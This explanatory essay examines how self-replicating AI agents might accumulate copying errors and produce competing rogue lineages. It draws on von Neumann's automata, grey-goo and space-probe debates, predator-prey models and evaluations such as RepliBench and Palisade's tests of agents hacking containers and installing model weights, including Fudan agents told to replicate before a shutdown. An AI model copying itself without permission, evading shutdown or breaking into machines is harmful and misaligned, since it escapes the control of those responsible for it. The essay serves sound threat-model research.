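# Self-replicating AI agents and imperfect copies: how copying errors could produce competing rogue systems

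## What a replicator is and what an AI agent would have to copy

A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to be made, whether it is a molecule, a machine or a program. Cells replicate by dividing, viruses by using the machinery of the cells they infect, and computer worms by sending their own code from one machine to the next. AI agents are programs in which a language model takes actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. They may also be replicators, since some have copied their own model files in laboratory tests. An agent that did so outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it would be a rogue agent.

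One worry about rogue agents concerns the copies more than the original. It is a chain of five claims:

1. An AI agent copies itself without permission.
2. Some of the copies differ from it.
3. Those copies pass their differences on when they copy themselves in turn.
4. The differences affect which copies spread.
5. Some of the resulting lineages (a lineage is a chain of copies descended from one ancestor) compete with the original or defeat it.

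Much the same chain appears in older arguments about grey goo, imagined swarms of tiny machines that copy themselves without limit.

Each of the five claims can be false even if the ones before it are true. The agent may lack the money or access to set up a copy. The copies may be exact, as copies of computer files usually are. A copy may differ only in running on a slower machine, in which case its own copies, on other machines, will not inherit the difference. Copies may pass on a difference for many generations without it affecting how numerous they become. A lineage may outgrow the original without interfering with it. The whole scenario is therefore at most as probable as the least probable claim. Evidence for one claim, such as evidence that agents can copy themselves, does little to support the others.

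### A description used twice

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to build another like itself. He started from the puzzle of why organisms do not get simpler with every generation, as machines that make machines seemingly should. A machine tool needs a full description of its product as well as the means to make it, so the tool is more complicated than the product.

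Von Neumann's answer appears in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and at greater length in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited from von Neumann's lectures and an unfinished manuscript. The machine has a builder, A, which assembles any object from loose parts by following a description of it. It also has a copier, B, which only duplicates descriptions, and a control unit, C, which runs the other two in the right order. M stands for A, B and C together, and d(M) is a description of M, stored on something like a punched tape. The control unit first makes the builder follow d(M), which yields a new M. It then makes the copier duplicate d(M), inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it, so that M + d(M) has produced another M + d(M).

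The machine uses its description twice. The builder follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. If the description had to cover the whole offspring, including the tape, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. Copying the description without interpreting it avoids this regress. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, treats this double use as the fundamental feature of the design.

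It also determines which errors last. Von Neumann added a part D, a by-product that the machine builds but does not need for reproduction, and considered a random change to one element of the system. A change in the working A, B or C usually stops reproduction; for instance, the control unit may fail to start the copier. If the change is in the description of A, B or C, the parent builds an altered machine that cannot reproduce. If it is in the description of D, the next machine makes D′ instead of D, reproduces normally and passes the change on. Von Neumann expected most random changes to be lethal.

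A machine's offspring inherit errors in its description, but not errors made in building it. If the builder assembles D wrongly, the result is one odd machine with a correct description, and that machine's own offspring have a normal D again. If the copier alters the description of D, the new machine looks normal because the builder worked from the parent's intact tape, but the alteration appears in that machine's offspring and in every later generation.

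Von Neumann proposed counting a system as self-reproducing only if it can undergo inheritable mutations, partly to exclude growing crystals. A program that makes only exact copies would fail his test, though it is still a replicator in the broad sense. He also noted that conflicts between the territories of reproducing machines can cause unforeseeable malfunctions, and he thought such conflicts might drive evolution among machines as they do in nature. He did not pursue the idea further, but said it deserved study.

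### Three conditions for natural selection

Inheritance is one of three conditions a population must meet to evolve. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the most cited statement of them: individuals must differ, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. None of these conditions requires genes or anything else specific to living things.

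Suppose a population holds 1,000 individuals of an old type, which split in two every two days, and one individual of a new type, which splits every day. Offspring inherit their parent's type. After 20 days there are 1,024,000 of the old type and 1,048,576 of the new, and after 30 days the new type makes up 97 per cent of the population. If both types split at the same rate, the new type would stay at one in 1,001, and if the first new individual's offspring did not inherit its speed, they would split at the old rate and remain a tiny share of the population.

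The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used a case like this to correct the textbooks (Godfrey-Smith 2007, *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*). Every individual, old type or new, leaves exactly two offspring, so the two types are equally successful under a definition that only counts offspring. But the new type grows faster, by a factor of 2 a day compared with √2 for the old type.

In this example, neither type takes anything from the other, and the old type grows more than thirty-thousandfold while its share of the population collapses. Lewontin made the same point, that selection doesn't require scarcity, with two strains of bacteria that have more broth than they can use. So the fourth claim in the chain can be true while the fifth is false, because a variant can come to dominate a population while the original is still growing.

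Three of Godfrey-Smith's other clarifications matter for programs. Inheritance can be far from perfect, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the population. Variation doesn't have to be random, so an agent that deliberately rewrote its copies' instructions would supply variation just as a disk error would. Finally, if defenders delete one kind of rogue agent and miss another, the mix of agents changes, but evolution by natural selection also requires the survivors to copy themselves.

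Whether a difference between copies matters also depends on their surroundings. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group in which strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, copied themselves in a test tube. An ordinary strain and a mutant both doubled every minute. When the researchers added a substance that interferes with RNA synthesis, the ordinary strain took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. A quirk in a copied agent could likewise be irrelevant on an unguarded network but decisive on one where somebody is looking for the agent.

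### The parts of an AI agent

Applying this to an AI agent requires knowing what would count as its description. A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it becomes an agent only when other software, called the harness, supplies at least a memory and some tools. The harness sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model proposes, feeds the result back and repeats. Without this loop, the system answers once and stops, according to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026). *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula agent = model + harness.

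Definitions of the harness vary, but most use the term for code, instructions and memory together. It helps to treat these separately when describing copying, and to add two things the formula omits.

| Part | What it is | Does a copy inherit it from its parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced, stored as a large file | Yes, if the agent carries its own model; no, if it uses a model that a company runs |
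| Harness code | The program that calls the model and carries out its actions | Yes, if the parent passes on its own files; no, if the copy downloads a standard version |
| Instructions | Text that sets the agent's identity, goals and rules | Yes |
| Memory | Notes kept from earlier sessions | Yes, if the parent passes them on; otherwise the copy starts blank |
| Credentials | Passwords, access keys, payment accounts | As text, yes; whether they work is up to whoever issued them |
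| Machine | Processor, storage, network connection, electricity | No |

The text parts can be very small. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents, the opening instructions combine an identity, stored memories, behavioural rules and skills, which developers usually write in a few configuration files. Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of documents, can also move knowledge from text into the model's weights, as *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) explains. A copy that receives the new weights then has the knowledge without the documents.

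These files fit von Neumann's scheme well. A computer can copy a weight file byte for byte without interpreting it, and it can load the same file and run it. But the operating system does most of the copying, and software that the agent did not write does most of the building. The artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze responds to the objection that such a dependent agent does not replicate itself by arguing that no known organism would pass a stricter test (Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*). A virus brings little more than its genetic information, and the host cell supplies the raw materials, the metabolism and the copying machinery. Rented processors and public software play roughly the same role for an agent. This dependence leaves the agent vulnerable, because a company that closes an account stops every copy running on it.

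Agents vary in how much they must copy and how much their environment supplies. An agent that carries its own weights copies nearly everything except the machine. A text-defined agent, whose identity lies in small text files and which can run on different models, gets even its model from the environment. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* lists the choice of underlying model among the harness's settings, so such an agent can pass on the name of its model without passing on the model itself. If the company behind that model then updates it, every copy may behave differently because its environment has changed, without any mutation in the text files.

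An agent's memory has no good counterpart in von Neumann's basic machine or in most of biology. An agent's copies inherit what it wrote to memory if they receive the file, whereas animals mostly do not inherit what their parents learned. Von Neumann did consider machines that change their own description in response to outside stimuli, and he thought they were a step toward a theory of evolution. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which models AI development in evolutionary terms, treats inherited "model or agent configurations" as the counterpart of heritable traits, and agents and their developers edit these configurations all the time.

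Hintze argues that copying a weight file gives a perfect copy, so a model that reproduces this way does not evolve. That seems right for the weights, and if an agent consisted only of weights, it would undermine the argument that copying errors could produce competing systems. But an agent's description can also include its instructions and memory, and two agents with identical weights may differ in both.

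### Three kinds of flawed copy

"Imperfect copy" can mean a copy that does not work, a copy that works but behaves differently, or a copy that spreads better than its parent. Hintze's experiments contain an example of each. He used very small language models (roughly ten thousand to a million parameters) that reproduce by writing out a program. An enclosed computing environment runs that program, which trains the next model. The models occasionally write a wrong character, and these errors are the mutations.

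In his simplest lineage, each of three generations had 20 offspring, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The rest all had fatal errors. One offspring, for example, tried to save its model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", the name the environment required. A broken copy leaves no descendants, so it doesn't compete for long, but a lineage that produces too many broken copies dies out. The error threshold is the mutation rate above which selection can no longer preserve the original sequence. How often errors are fatal depends on what is being copied. A single wrong character can stop a computer program, while plain-language instructions with a misspelt word would probably still work, so text-defined agents may produce fewer broken copies and more altered ones.

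Altered but working copies appeared in a lineage that carried 100 questions with their answers, which had no influence on reproduction. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had mutated and the models answered 84 of the questions correctly, but they kept reproducing. This is von Neumann's change from D to D′. A distorted goal or a lost restriction in an AI agent would be the same kind of change, provided the agent could still copy itself equally well. Such a copy might be more or less dangerous than its parent, but it would have no advantage in spreading and could gain a share of the population only by luck.

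In one example of a copy that spreads better than its original, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier, which made only 2 exact copies among 24 offspring. One mutation deleted a line break, which disabled two settings and made the network slightly larger. A model with this mutation made 12 exact copies out of 21, and a second mutation of the same sort raised this to 21 out of 25. After 16 generations, all 88 models that could still reproduce descended from the ancestor through both mutations. The original type had disappeared without being attacked, because the population had a fixed number of places and the more accurate copiers filled them.

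A replicator that copies itself quickly can still die out if its offspring cannot reproduce. In an earlier run, Hintze chose the parents of each generation only by how fast they replicated. A mutant that had damaged its own settings barely trained its model and replicated extremely quickly. It took 99 of the 100 parental places in generation 17, but none of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

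## Grey goo and space probes: the first arguments about mutating machines

By the 1980s, engineers and astronomers were arguing about machines that copy themselves out of control. The engineers worried about grey goo, and the astronomers about probes that would multiply from star to star. The grey-goo scenario needs only rapid growth, so copying errors hardly matter to it, but several astronomers thought errors would determine what happened to the probes.

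### Growth without mutation

Grey goo comes from *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. The book is about assemblers, programmed machines that would build things molecule by molecule. An assembler could build almost anything, including another assembler.

Drexler imagined one such machine in a bottle of chemicals. It contains about a billion atoms and takes 1,000 seconds, or roughly 17 minutes, to build a copy of itself. The copies do the same, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. After 36 doublings (10 hours) there would be about 69 billion machines, weighing about a milligram in total. After 66 doublings (18 hours) they would weigh more than a tonne, and after 138 doublings (38 hours) more than the Earth. Drexler added that the chemicals would run out long before then.

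He feared a replicator that could live outside the bottle. Artificial "bacteria" tough enough to eat almost anything could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, the book gave the subject only two paragraphs and a footnote, but magazines soon spread the phrase "grey goo".

The grey goo scenario doesn't require copying errors. The replicators could all be identical, and exact copying would help them because no offspring would be lost to errors. They compete with living things, much as an imported weed competes with native plants, and they win because of their design. Of the five claims about rogue agents, the scenario depends only on the one about copying without permission.

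Mutation could still matter at the beginning if it turned a replicator that depends on its bottle into one that can survive outside it, but a single copying error is very unlikely to do this. The mutant would have to find natural materials, break them down and turn them into parts, none of which its parent could do.

### Drexler's case against machine evolution

Drexler doubted that designed replicators would evolve as organisms do, because their designs would be brittle and they could check their copies for errors.

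Brittleness depends on how parts fit together. If a mutation makes a cell produce more of some enzyme, the extra enzyme drifts through the cell and other processes adjust to it, but a gear with one extra tooth jams against its neighbour. For the larger gear to improve the machine, the neighbouring parts would have to change to match in the same copy. If an improvement needs three particular changes and each has a one-in-a-million chance, all three occur together in one copy out of 10¹⁸. An organism can often reach a similar improvement through three separate steps, each harmless or useful by itself.

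Hintze's experiments give some support for this, since all 17 altered copies in his simplest lineage were broken. But another of his lineages improved twice, each time through a single deletion. Taylor and Dorin's chapter *More Recent Developments* describes how computer programs also evolved in Tierra, a system built by the ecologist Tom Ray, where they copied themselves imperfectly and competed for memory. So a designed replicator can evolve if it can survive enough of its possible errors. Brittleness makes useful errors rarer, but a population of billions partly makes up for that by producing more errors.

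The argument from error checking is stronger. Suppose a replicator's description is a billion bits long, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the replicator copies it. Without any checks, every offspring would inherit about 1,000 errors. Suppose instead that the replicator stores three versions of the description and uses the majority value for each bit. An error then gets through only if two of the three versions have flipped in the same place. The probability of that is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per bit, so about one offspring in 300 would have an error. With seven stored versions, four would have to flip in the same place, and only about one offspring in 30 trillion would have an error. At that rate, Drexler's 69 billion machines would probably include no mutants.

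This calculation assumes that the flips are independent. A faulty comparing device that misreads the same bit in all seven versions would violate that assumption. In von Neumann's terms, the fault is a building error, so the replicator's offspring would have working devices again, but they would inherit any errors the faulty device let into the description, possibly including errors in the plans for the comparing device.

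It also assumes that designers want exact copies. In 1980, a NASA study team considered factories that could reproduce themselves on the Moon and elsewhere in space. Taylor and Dorin quote its conclusion that a machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself. Error checking would not prevent those changes from being copied, since it would preserve whatever the machine had written into its own program. In 2000, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, recommended against replicator designs that could survive mutation or evolve, which would make little sense if designed replicators could not evolve.

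### Heat, raw materials and factories

Even replicators that copy themselves exactly face physical limits. Robert Freitas (2000) estimated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* how fast replicators could consume all life on Earth, a process he called global ecophagy. He considered how fast they could spread, the energy and chemical elements they would need, the resistance of living ecosystems and the heat they would give off.

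The need to spread out is enough to stop replicators from continuing to double. Once they have consumed the material in a patch, those in the middle have nothing left to build with, so only those near the edge can reproduce. If the edge advances at a constant speed, the patch's area grows with the square of time, far slower than doubling every 17 minutes.

Freitas estimated that turning living matter into replicators would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram, most of which would end up as heat. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, would need around 20 months to finish. Faster ones would produce more warming and be detected sooner. He concluded that careful monitoring would detect every scenario he examined early enough for people to respond.

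The figures are roughly consistent. If the dry weight of all living things is around a trillion tonnes, converting it at 100 megajoules per kilogram releases 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months, that is 3.7 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about the same as the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Converting it in Drexler's "matter of days" would release heat many times faster. Freitas's optimism still depends on somebody watching for the heat and having a defence ready.

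By 2004, Drexler thought the scenario had distracted people from more serious questions. He and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that a nanotechnology industry would not need replicators that live on their own. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) said the paper's message was that systems that do not replicate themselves make molecular manufacturing simpler and more efficient. He still called runaway replicators theoretically possible in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004).

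Phoenix and Drexler proposed factories full of tiny machines fixed in place, which could not move about, run on natural materials or mutate gradually. Such a factory can still grow exponentially. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe robotic arms on two facing surfaces that build more arms in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, but only while an outside source supplies the parts, power and control signals.

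Even if nobody needs a free-living replicator, somebody might build one anyway. Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. Their argument applies poorly to AI agents, because the things an agent would need to copy itself (a computer, a network connection and permission to run commands) also make it useful for ordinary work.

### Tipler's probes and Sagan's reply

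The argument about space probes began with the question of whether aliens exist. In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler reasoned that any species that wanted to explore the Galaxy would eventually build self-replicating machines, which he called von Neumann probes. According to Taylor and Dorin, they appealed to him because a single probe that reached another solar system could use everything there to make more probes or anything else its owners wanted. The copies would then leave for the next stars and repeat the process. Tipler thought that exploring the Galaxy this way would take less than 300 million years, according to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, whereas the Galaxy is more than 10 billion years old. Since no probes are here, he concluded that no other intelligent species exists.

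Tipler's argument is a version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if they ought to be common. It drew objections about mutation almost at once. *Don't build von neumann machines* (Science Frontiers, 1982) summarised letters to *Physics Today* pointing out that radiation in space could alter a probe's programs and memory, and so change its behaviour and objectives.

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman made the best-known reply in 1983. According to Centauri Dreams, they thought a prudent civilisation would never build such probes because doing so would be suicidal. One danger was mutation. As the forum post *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI* relays the argument, a copying error might lead probes to destroy their makers' home world, or remove any limit the makers had set on how fast the probes reproduce.

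The worry about a broken limit is more interesting in evolutionary terms. Suppose every probe stops after making ten copies, and an error deletes the instruction to stop. The altered probe makes more copies than its relatives do, and those copies also lack the instruction. Natural selection would favour that error wherever it occurred, while nothing in particular would favour an error that sent a probe home to attack its makers. The same asymmetry would hold for an AI agent whose instructions limited how often it could copy itself.

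Sagan and Newman also estimated how many probes unlimited growth would produce. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reports their figure as about 10⁴⁷ after 150 generations, or slightly more than two offspring per probe, at which point the probes would start to cannibalise each other. The Galaxy's mass is very roughly 10⁴² kilograms, which would leave each probe about a hundredth of a gram, so the figure cannot be a forecast. Growth would have to stop far earlier, and for probes still trying to reproduce, much of the usable material would already be inside other probes.

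Defenders of the probes replied that machines, unlike organisms, are designed. Keith Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argued that worries about mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes, partly by comparing the number of times probes replicate with the number of times cells divide in a human body. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, agreed with that conclusion but criticised the comparison. They argued that a probe would have many parts comparable to cells, as well as complex software, so copying one probe involves the equivalent of far more than one cell division.

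The number of copying steps also depends on what one counts. The Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and a single probe would need only 37 doublings to produce one for each star. But a lineage that crosses the Galaxy's 100,000 light years in hops of ten light years copies itself 10,000 times in a row. Errors accumulate with each copy, so probes at the far side would carry many more of them than the doubling calculation suggests. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* assumes that copying is accurate enough to rule out an error catastrophe, the fatal build-up of errors that Axel Kowald had proposed as an explanation for the absence of probes.

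Duncan Forgan (2019) points out a simpler problem with Sagan and Newman's answer in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*. It relies on every civilisation, and every group within each one, showing the same restraint. One reckless group would be enough to fill the Galaxy with probes. Alex Ellery (2022) judges in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that neither side clearly won the dispute.

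### Forgan's predators and prey

If somebody did build the probes, mutation might still explain why nobody sees them. A mutant might start using other probes as raw material. Forgan thought this would probably be the most energy-efficient way to build a new probe, presumably because the metals are already refined and the parts already made. These predators might then keep probes too rare to be noticed.

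To test the idea, Forgan used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use to describe how the numbers of predators and their prey affect each other. He applied them separately at each star. With R for the number of prey probes at a star and P for the number of predators, both in thousands, and with simplified letters for the rates, they are:

dR/dt = b·R·(1 − R/K) − a·R·P − outflow + inflow

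dP/dt = c·P·R − m·P − outflow + inflow

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two numbers change, per million years.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the main run |
|---|---|---|
| b·R | Prey building copies of themselves from raw material | b = 0.6 |
| (1 − R/K) | A brake on that growth, which reaches zero when the prey number K, the most the star can support | K = 20 (20,000 probes) |
| a·R·P | Prey lost to predators, in proportion to how often the two meet | a = 1.33 |
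| c·P·R | New predators built out of captured prey | c = 1 |
| m·P | Predators that break down | m = 1 |
| Outflow and inflow | Probes leaving for neighbouring stars and arriving from them; the longer the journey, the smaller the flow | Outflow parameter 0.001 |

Forgan placed 500 stars at random in a ring between roughly 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the Galaxy. He connected them with a minimum spanning tree, which links all the stars with the least total distance and no loops. One star began with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators, and the rest were empty.

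Before running the whole network, he tested the equations on one isolated star. Without the brake, the two populations rose and fell in a cycle of 8.6 million years. Predators multiplied until prey became scarce, then died off, and the prey recovered. With the brake, the swings shrank and both populations settled at constant numbers. The full network behaved much the same way, except that probes needed time to reach every star.

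He then varied the conditions:

- When he cut the outflow parameter from 0.001 to one in a billion, the stars took 200 to 400 million years to fill up and settle, but the final totals were much the same.
- When he let the prey's growth rate vary between stars, from 0.5 to 2.0, the totals kept oscillating.
- When he let K vary from 5,000 to 30,000 probes, the totals fluctuated without a clear period, and predators and prey at the same star no longer kept time with each other.
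- When he let the outflow parameter vary between 0.0001 and 0.001, individual stars again fell out of step, while predators and prey across the whole network still oscillated with the same period.

Predators did not wipe out the prey in any of these runs. Forgan concluded that predation would leave far too many probes to explain why nobody has seen one.

That conclusion concerns the Fermi paradox, and an astronomer would still have plenty of probes to find. But whoever built the original probes would have lost most of them. In the main run, the predator equation balances when c·R = m, so each star ends up with R = 1, or 1,000 prey, along with about 430 mutant predators. Without predators, the star would support 20,000 prey, so the mutants have eliminated 95 per cent of the original type.

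The prey also survive largely because of the form of the equations. Forgan's predators can build copies only from prey, so they starve when prey become rare. The model does not include mutation either. Predators are present from the start, so the results cannot be used to estimate how likely a copying error is to create one.

### Predators with another source of food

Yifan Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected to the assumption about food. A fox cannot live on grass, but the ancestors of a predatory probe built themselves out of asteroids, and there is no obvious reason why a mutation that let it eat other probes would also stop it from using asteroids. With x for the original probes and y for the predators, their equations are:

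dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here α is the originals' growth rate, β is the rate at which predators destroy them, δ is the rate at which predators gain from destroying originals, and γ is the predators' death rate. The new terms are Ay, the copies that predators build from ordinary raw material, and Bx, the originals that mutate into predators.

If A is larger than γ, the predators keep multiplying even when they have nothing to hunt. Eventually y exceeds (α − B)/β, and from then on the predators destroy originals faster than the originals can reproduce. The originals die out, and the predators fill the Galaxy. This happens even if B is zero, meaning that a single mutation created the first predators and no more arose by mutation.

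In the example that Chen and colleagues plot, the predators breed more slowly than the originals. On raw material alone, they grow at a net rate of 0.75, against 0.99 for the originals. They win because they can eat the originals, which cannot eat them back. A mutant may therefore replace its ancestor without being better at copying itself, provided it can take the ancestor's resources.

Their result is weakened by the omission of any limit on population, which they justified by reasoning that a galaxy's resources are vast. If scarcity kept the predators below (α − B)/β, the originals would survive. Whether mutants drive their ancestor extinct therefore depends on how densely they can pack into the places it occupies. Neither model derives that density from anything known about real machines.

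Chen and colleagues also considered how a probe would become a predator. Sensible engineers would program probes to recognise each other, with enough tolerance that slightly altered copies still counted as relatives. An error that damaged this recognition would turn a probe into a predator. Chen and colleagues advise against making such a probe shut itself down, as a cell with damaged DNA often does, because linking recognition to the search for raw material makes it more likely that one mutation will disturb both. The result could be a probe that consumes only its relatives, and the fleet would stop growing exponentially. This advice suits a designer who wants as many probes as possible, of the original kind or not, but someone trying to contain the probes would want the opposite.

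### From probes to software

Copying a file uses almost no material or energy, but the copy can reproduce only if it runs, which takes a processor, memory and electricity. The software equivalent of K is therefore the number of suitable machines that agents can reach and keep. If there were a million of them, an agent that started on one machine would fill them all in 20 doublings. After that, one lineage could spread only by displacing another. Defenders cannot reduce the material in an asteroid belt, but they can lower K for software by closing accounts or repairing security holes.

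Predation would work differently among agents, because a probe has to destroy another probe to use its metal, but an agent can copy another agent's files and leave it running. It gains from removing the other agent only if it wants something they cannot share, such as processor time or control of an account. For a mutant agent, Chen and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic than Forgan's, because an agent that took over machines from its relatives could presumably still take over machines from anyone else.

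Distance limits a self-copying program much less than it limits goo or probes. Goo spreads at its edges and a probe may travel for thousands of years, but a program can reach a machine on another continent in a fraction of a second. File size is a more serious constraint. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a 500-gigabyte model file takes a little over an hour to send, about four times as long as Drexler's assembler took to copy itself. The instructions and memory of a text-defined agent might come to 100 kilobytes, which the same connection carries in under a thousandth of a second. Freitas expected fast replicators to be detectable by their heat. For an agent that carries its own model, the nearest equivalent would be the large file transfers, which a network operator could look for, but a text-defined agent's files would be hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic.

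Drexler's argument from error checking is even stronger for files than for assemblers, since computers already check most of what they store and send. His argument from brittleness is weaker, because it applies to program code but much less to plain-language instructions or to model weights. A language model usually still works after all its weights are rounded. Error checking, however, compares a copy only with its immediate parent. If an agent edits its own instructions before copying them, the copy will pass every check and still differ from the agent that started the lineage.

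## How AI agents copy themselves, and how well they do it in tests

To copy itself, an agent that carries its own model has to complete four stages:

1. It obtains a machine with enough memory and processing power. It may rent one, use one it can already reach, or break into one.
2. It moves its files there: the weights, the harness, the instructions and any memory.
3. It starts the model by installing the software that runs it and fitting that software to the new hardware.
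4. It hands on the task by giving the new model a prompt and starting it as an agent.

After the second stage, the agent has only made a backup. After the third, it has a model that answers questions, but only the fourth stage produces something that might make a copy of its own. A text-defined agent can skip most of the third stage because a company already runs its model. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which stages the agent had to complete and which stage the researchers counted as success.

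### Tests up to 2025

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied this ability in 2023 under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". According to *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, agents of that period could carry out simple but risky operations and outline plausible plans for harder ones. They struggled with tasks that took many steps.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China claimed that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. They tested agents using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, or weights.) According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, in ten trials the Llama agent made a separate, working copy of itself 50 per cent of the time and the Qwen agent 90 per cent. With so few trials, the true rates could be anywhere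 from about 24 to 76 per cent for Llama and 60 to 98 per cent for Qwen.

The Fudan agents were following instructions. In one scenario, the researchers told them to replicate if a shutdown was coming, and in another, to make a copy that would copy itself in turn. The agents solved some problems without help, for example by ending conflicting processes or rebooting the system. But according to the critique *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, they made their copies on a separate filesystem that they could already reach. They therefore did not have to obtain a machine. The Fudan group's larger study in 2025 found that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves, but the researchers also gave those agents access to the place where the copy would run.

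*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separately tests four stages of autonomous replication: obtaining resources, extracting model weights from where they are stored, setting up copies on other machines, and staying on those machines for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 groups, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks.

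Those scores measure how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on 7 per cent of single attempts would score just above 50 per cent. Ten attempts may be realistic for a program that can keep trying, but not for one whose account is closed after the first failure. The models could rent cloud machines and extract weights from poorly protected storage, but they struggled to pass customer identity checks and to set up copies that kept running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

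The AI Security Institute warned that a model able to do each component task might still fail to do them in sequence. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 41 per cent of the time.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, rates the second Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and *RepliBench* as weak evidence that they cannot. The two results are compatible because the Fudan agents started with access to a suitable place for the copy, while *RepliBench* also tested whether models could get a machine and keep it. According to the review, neither study showed an agent replicating for a sustained period against realistic obstacles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, judged that AI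 systems could not yet combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. Within months, AI systems in experiments had combined several of these abilities, though in much easier conditions.

### Palisade's chain of copies

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a US AI safety group, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* in May 2026. It reports the first test known to them in which an agent broke into a machine and installed a full copy of itself there. Most of their runs used two containers, which are sealed-off environments that behave like separate computers. One held the agent, and the other held a web application with a weakness the researchers had planted. They prompted the agent to take over the second container and install a complete model and harness in it.

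The Qwen agents installed their own weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the Claude and GPT weights on their own servers, so the researchers gave the agents running on those models the files of Qwen3.5-122B to install instead.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Working copies | Attempts without a refusal | All attempts | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 | 25 | 26 | 0% |
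| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 | 31 | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 | 47 | 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 | 48 | 59 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | 36 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 | 37 | 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 | 36 | 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 | 47 | 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 | 85 | 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 | 36 | 82 | 33% |

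Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but refusals would slow a real lineage. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 7 per cent of its attempts and GPT-5.4 in 15 per cent.

The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 is the rate at which it installed Qwen, a different model running in a different harness, rather than a copy of itself. In von Neumann's terms, the builder had followed the description of another machine. If that Qwen agent attacked the same kind of target, it would succeed about 19 per cent of the time, as Qwen3.5-122B did in its own runs. The lineage would lose most of its ability in one generation and keep nothing from Claude except perhaps Claude's instructions.

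Breaking in was often easier than getting the copy to work. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 attempts it did not refuse. It moved the weights in 32 of them and started the software that runs the model in 26, but the model answered requests in only 6. For Qwen3.6-27B, the files arrived 27 times and the model ran 16 times. Even a perfect transfer of the weights does not guarantee a working copy, since the agent still has to set up a system that can run them.

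The researchers tested whether copies could make further copies by saving the state of a successfully converted machine, restarting from it and giving it a new target. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 attempts at this second step and in 6 of 94 at a third. If every agent had only one attempt, about one lineage in 900 would complete all three steps. A real agent could try more than once, but it would not have researchers restarting it from its best result.

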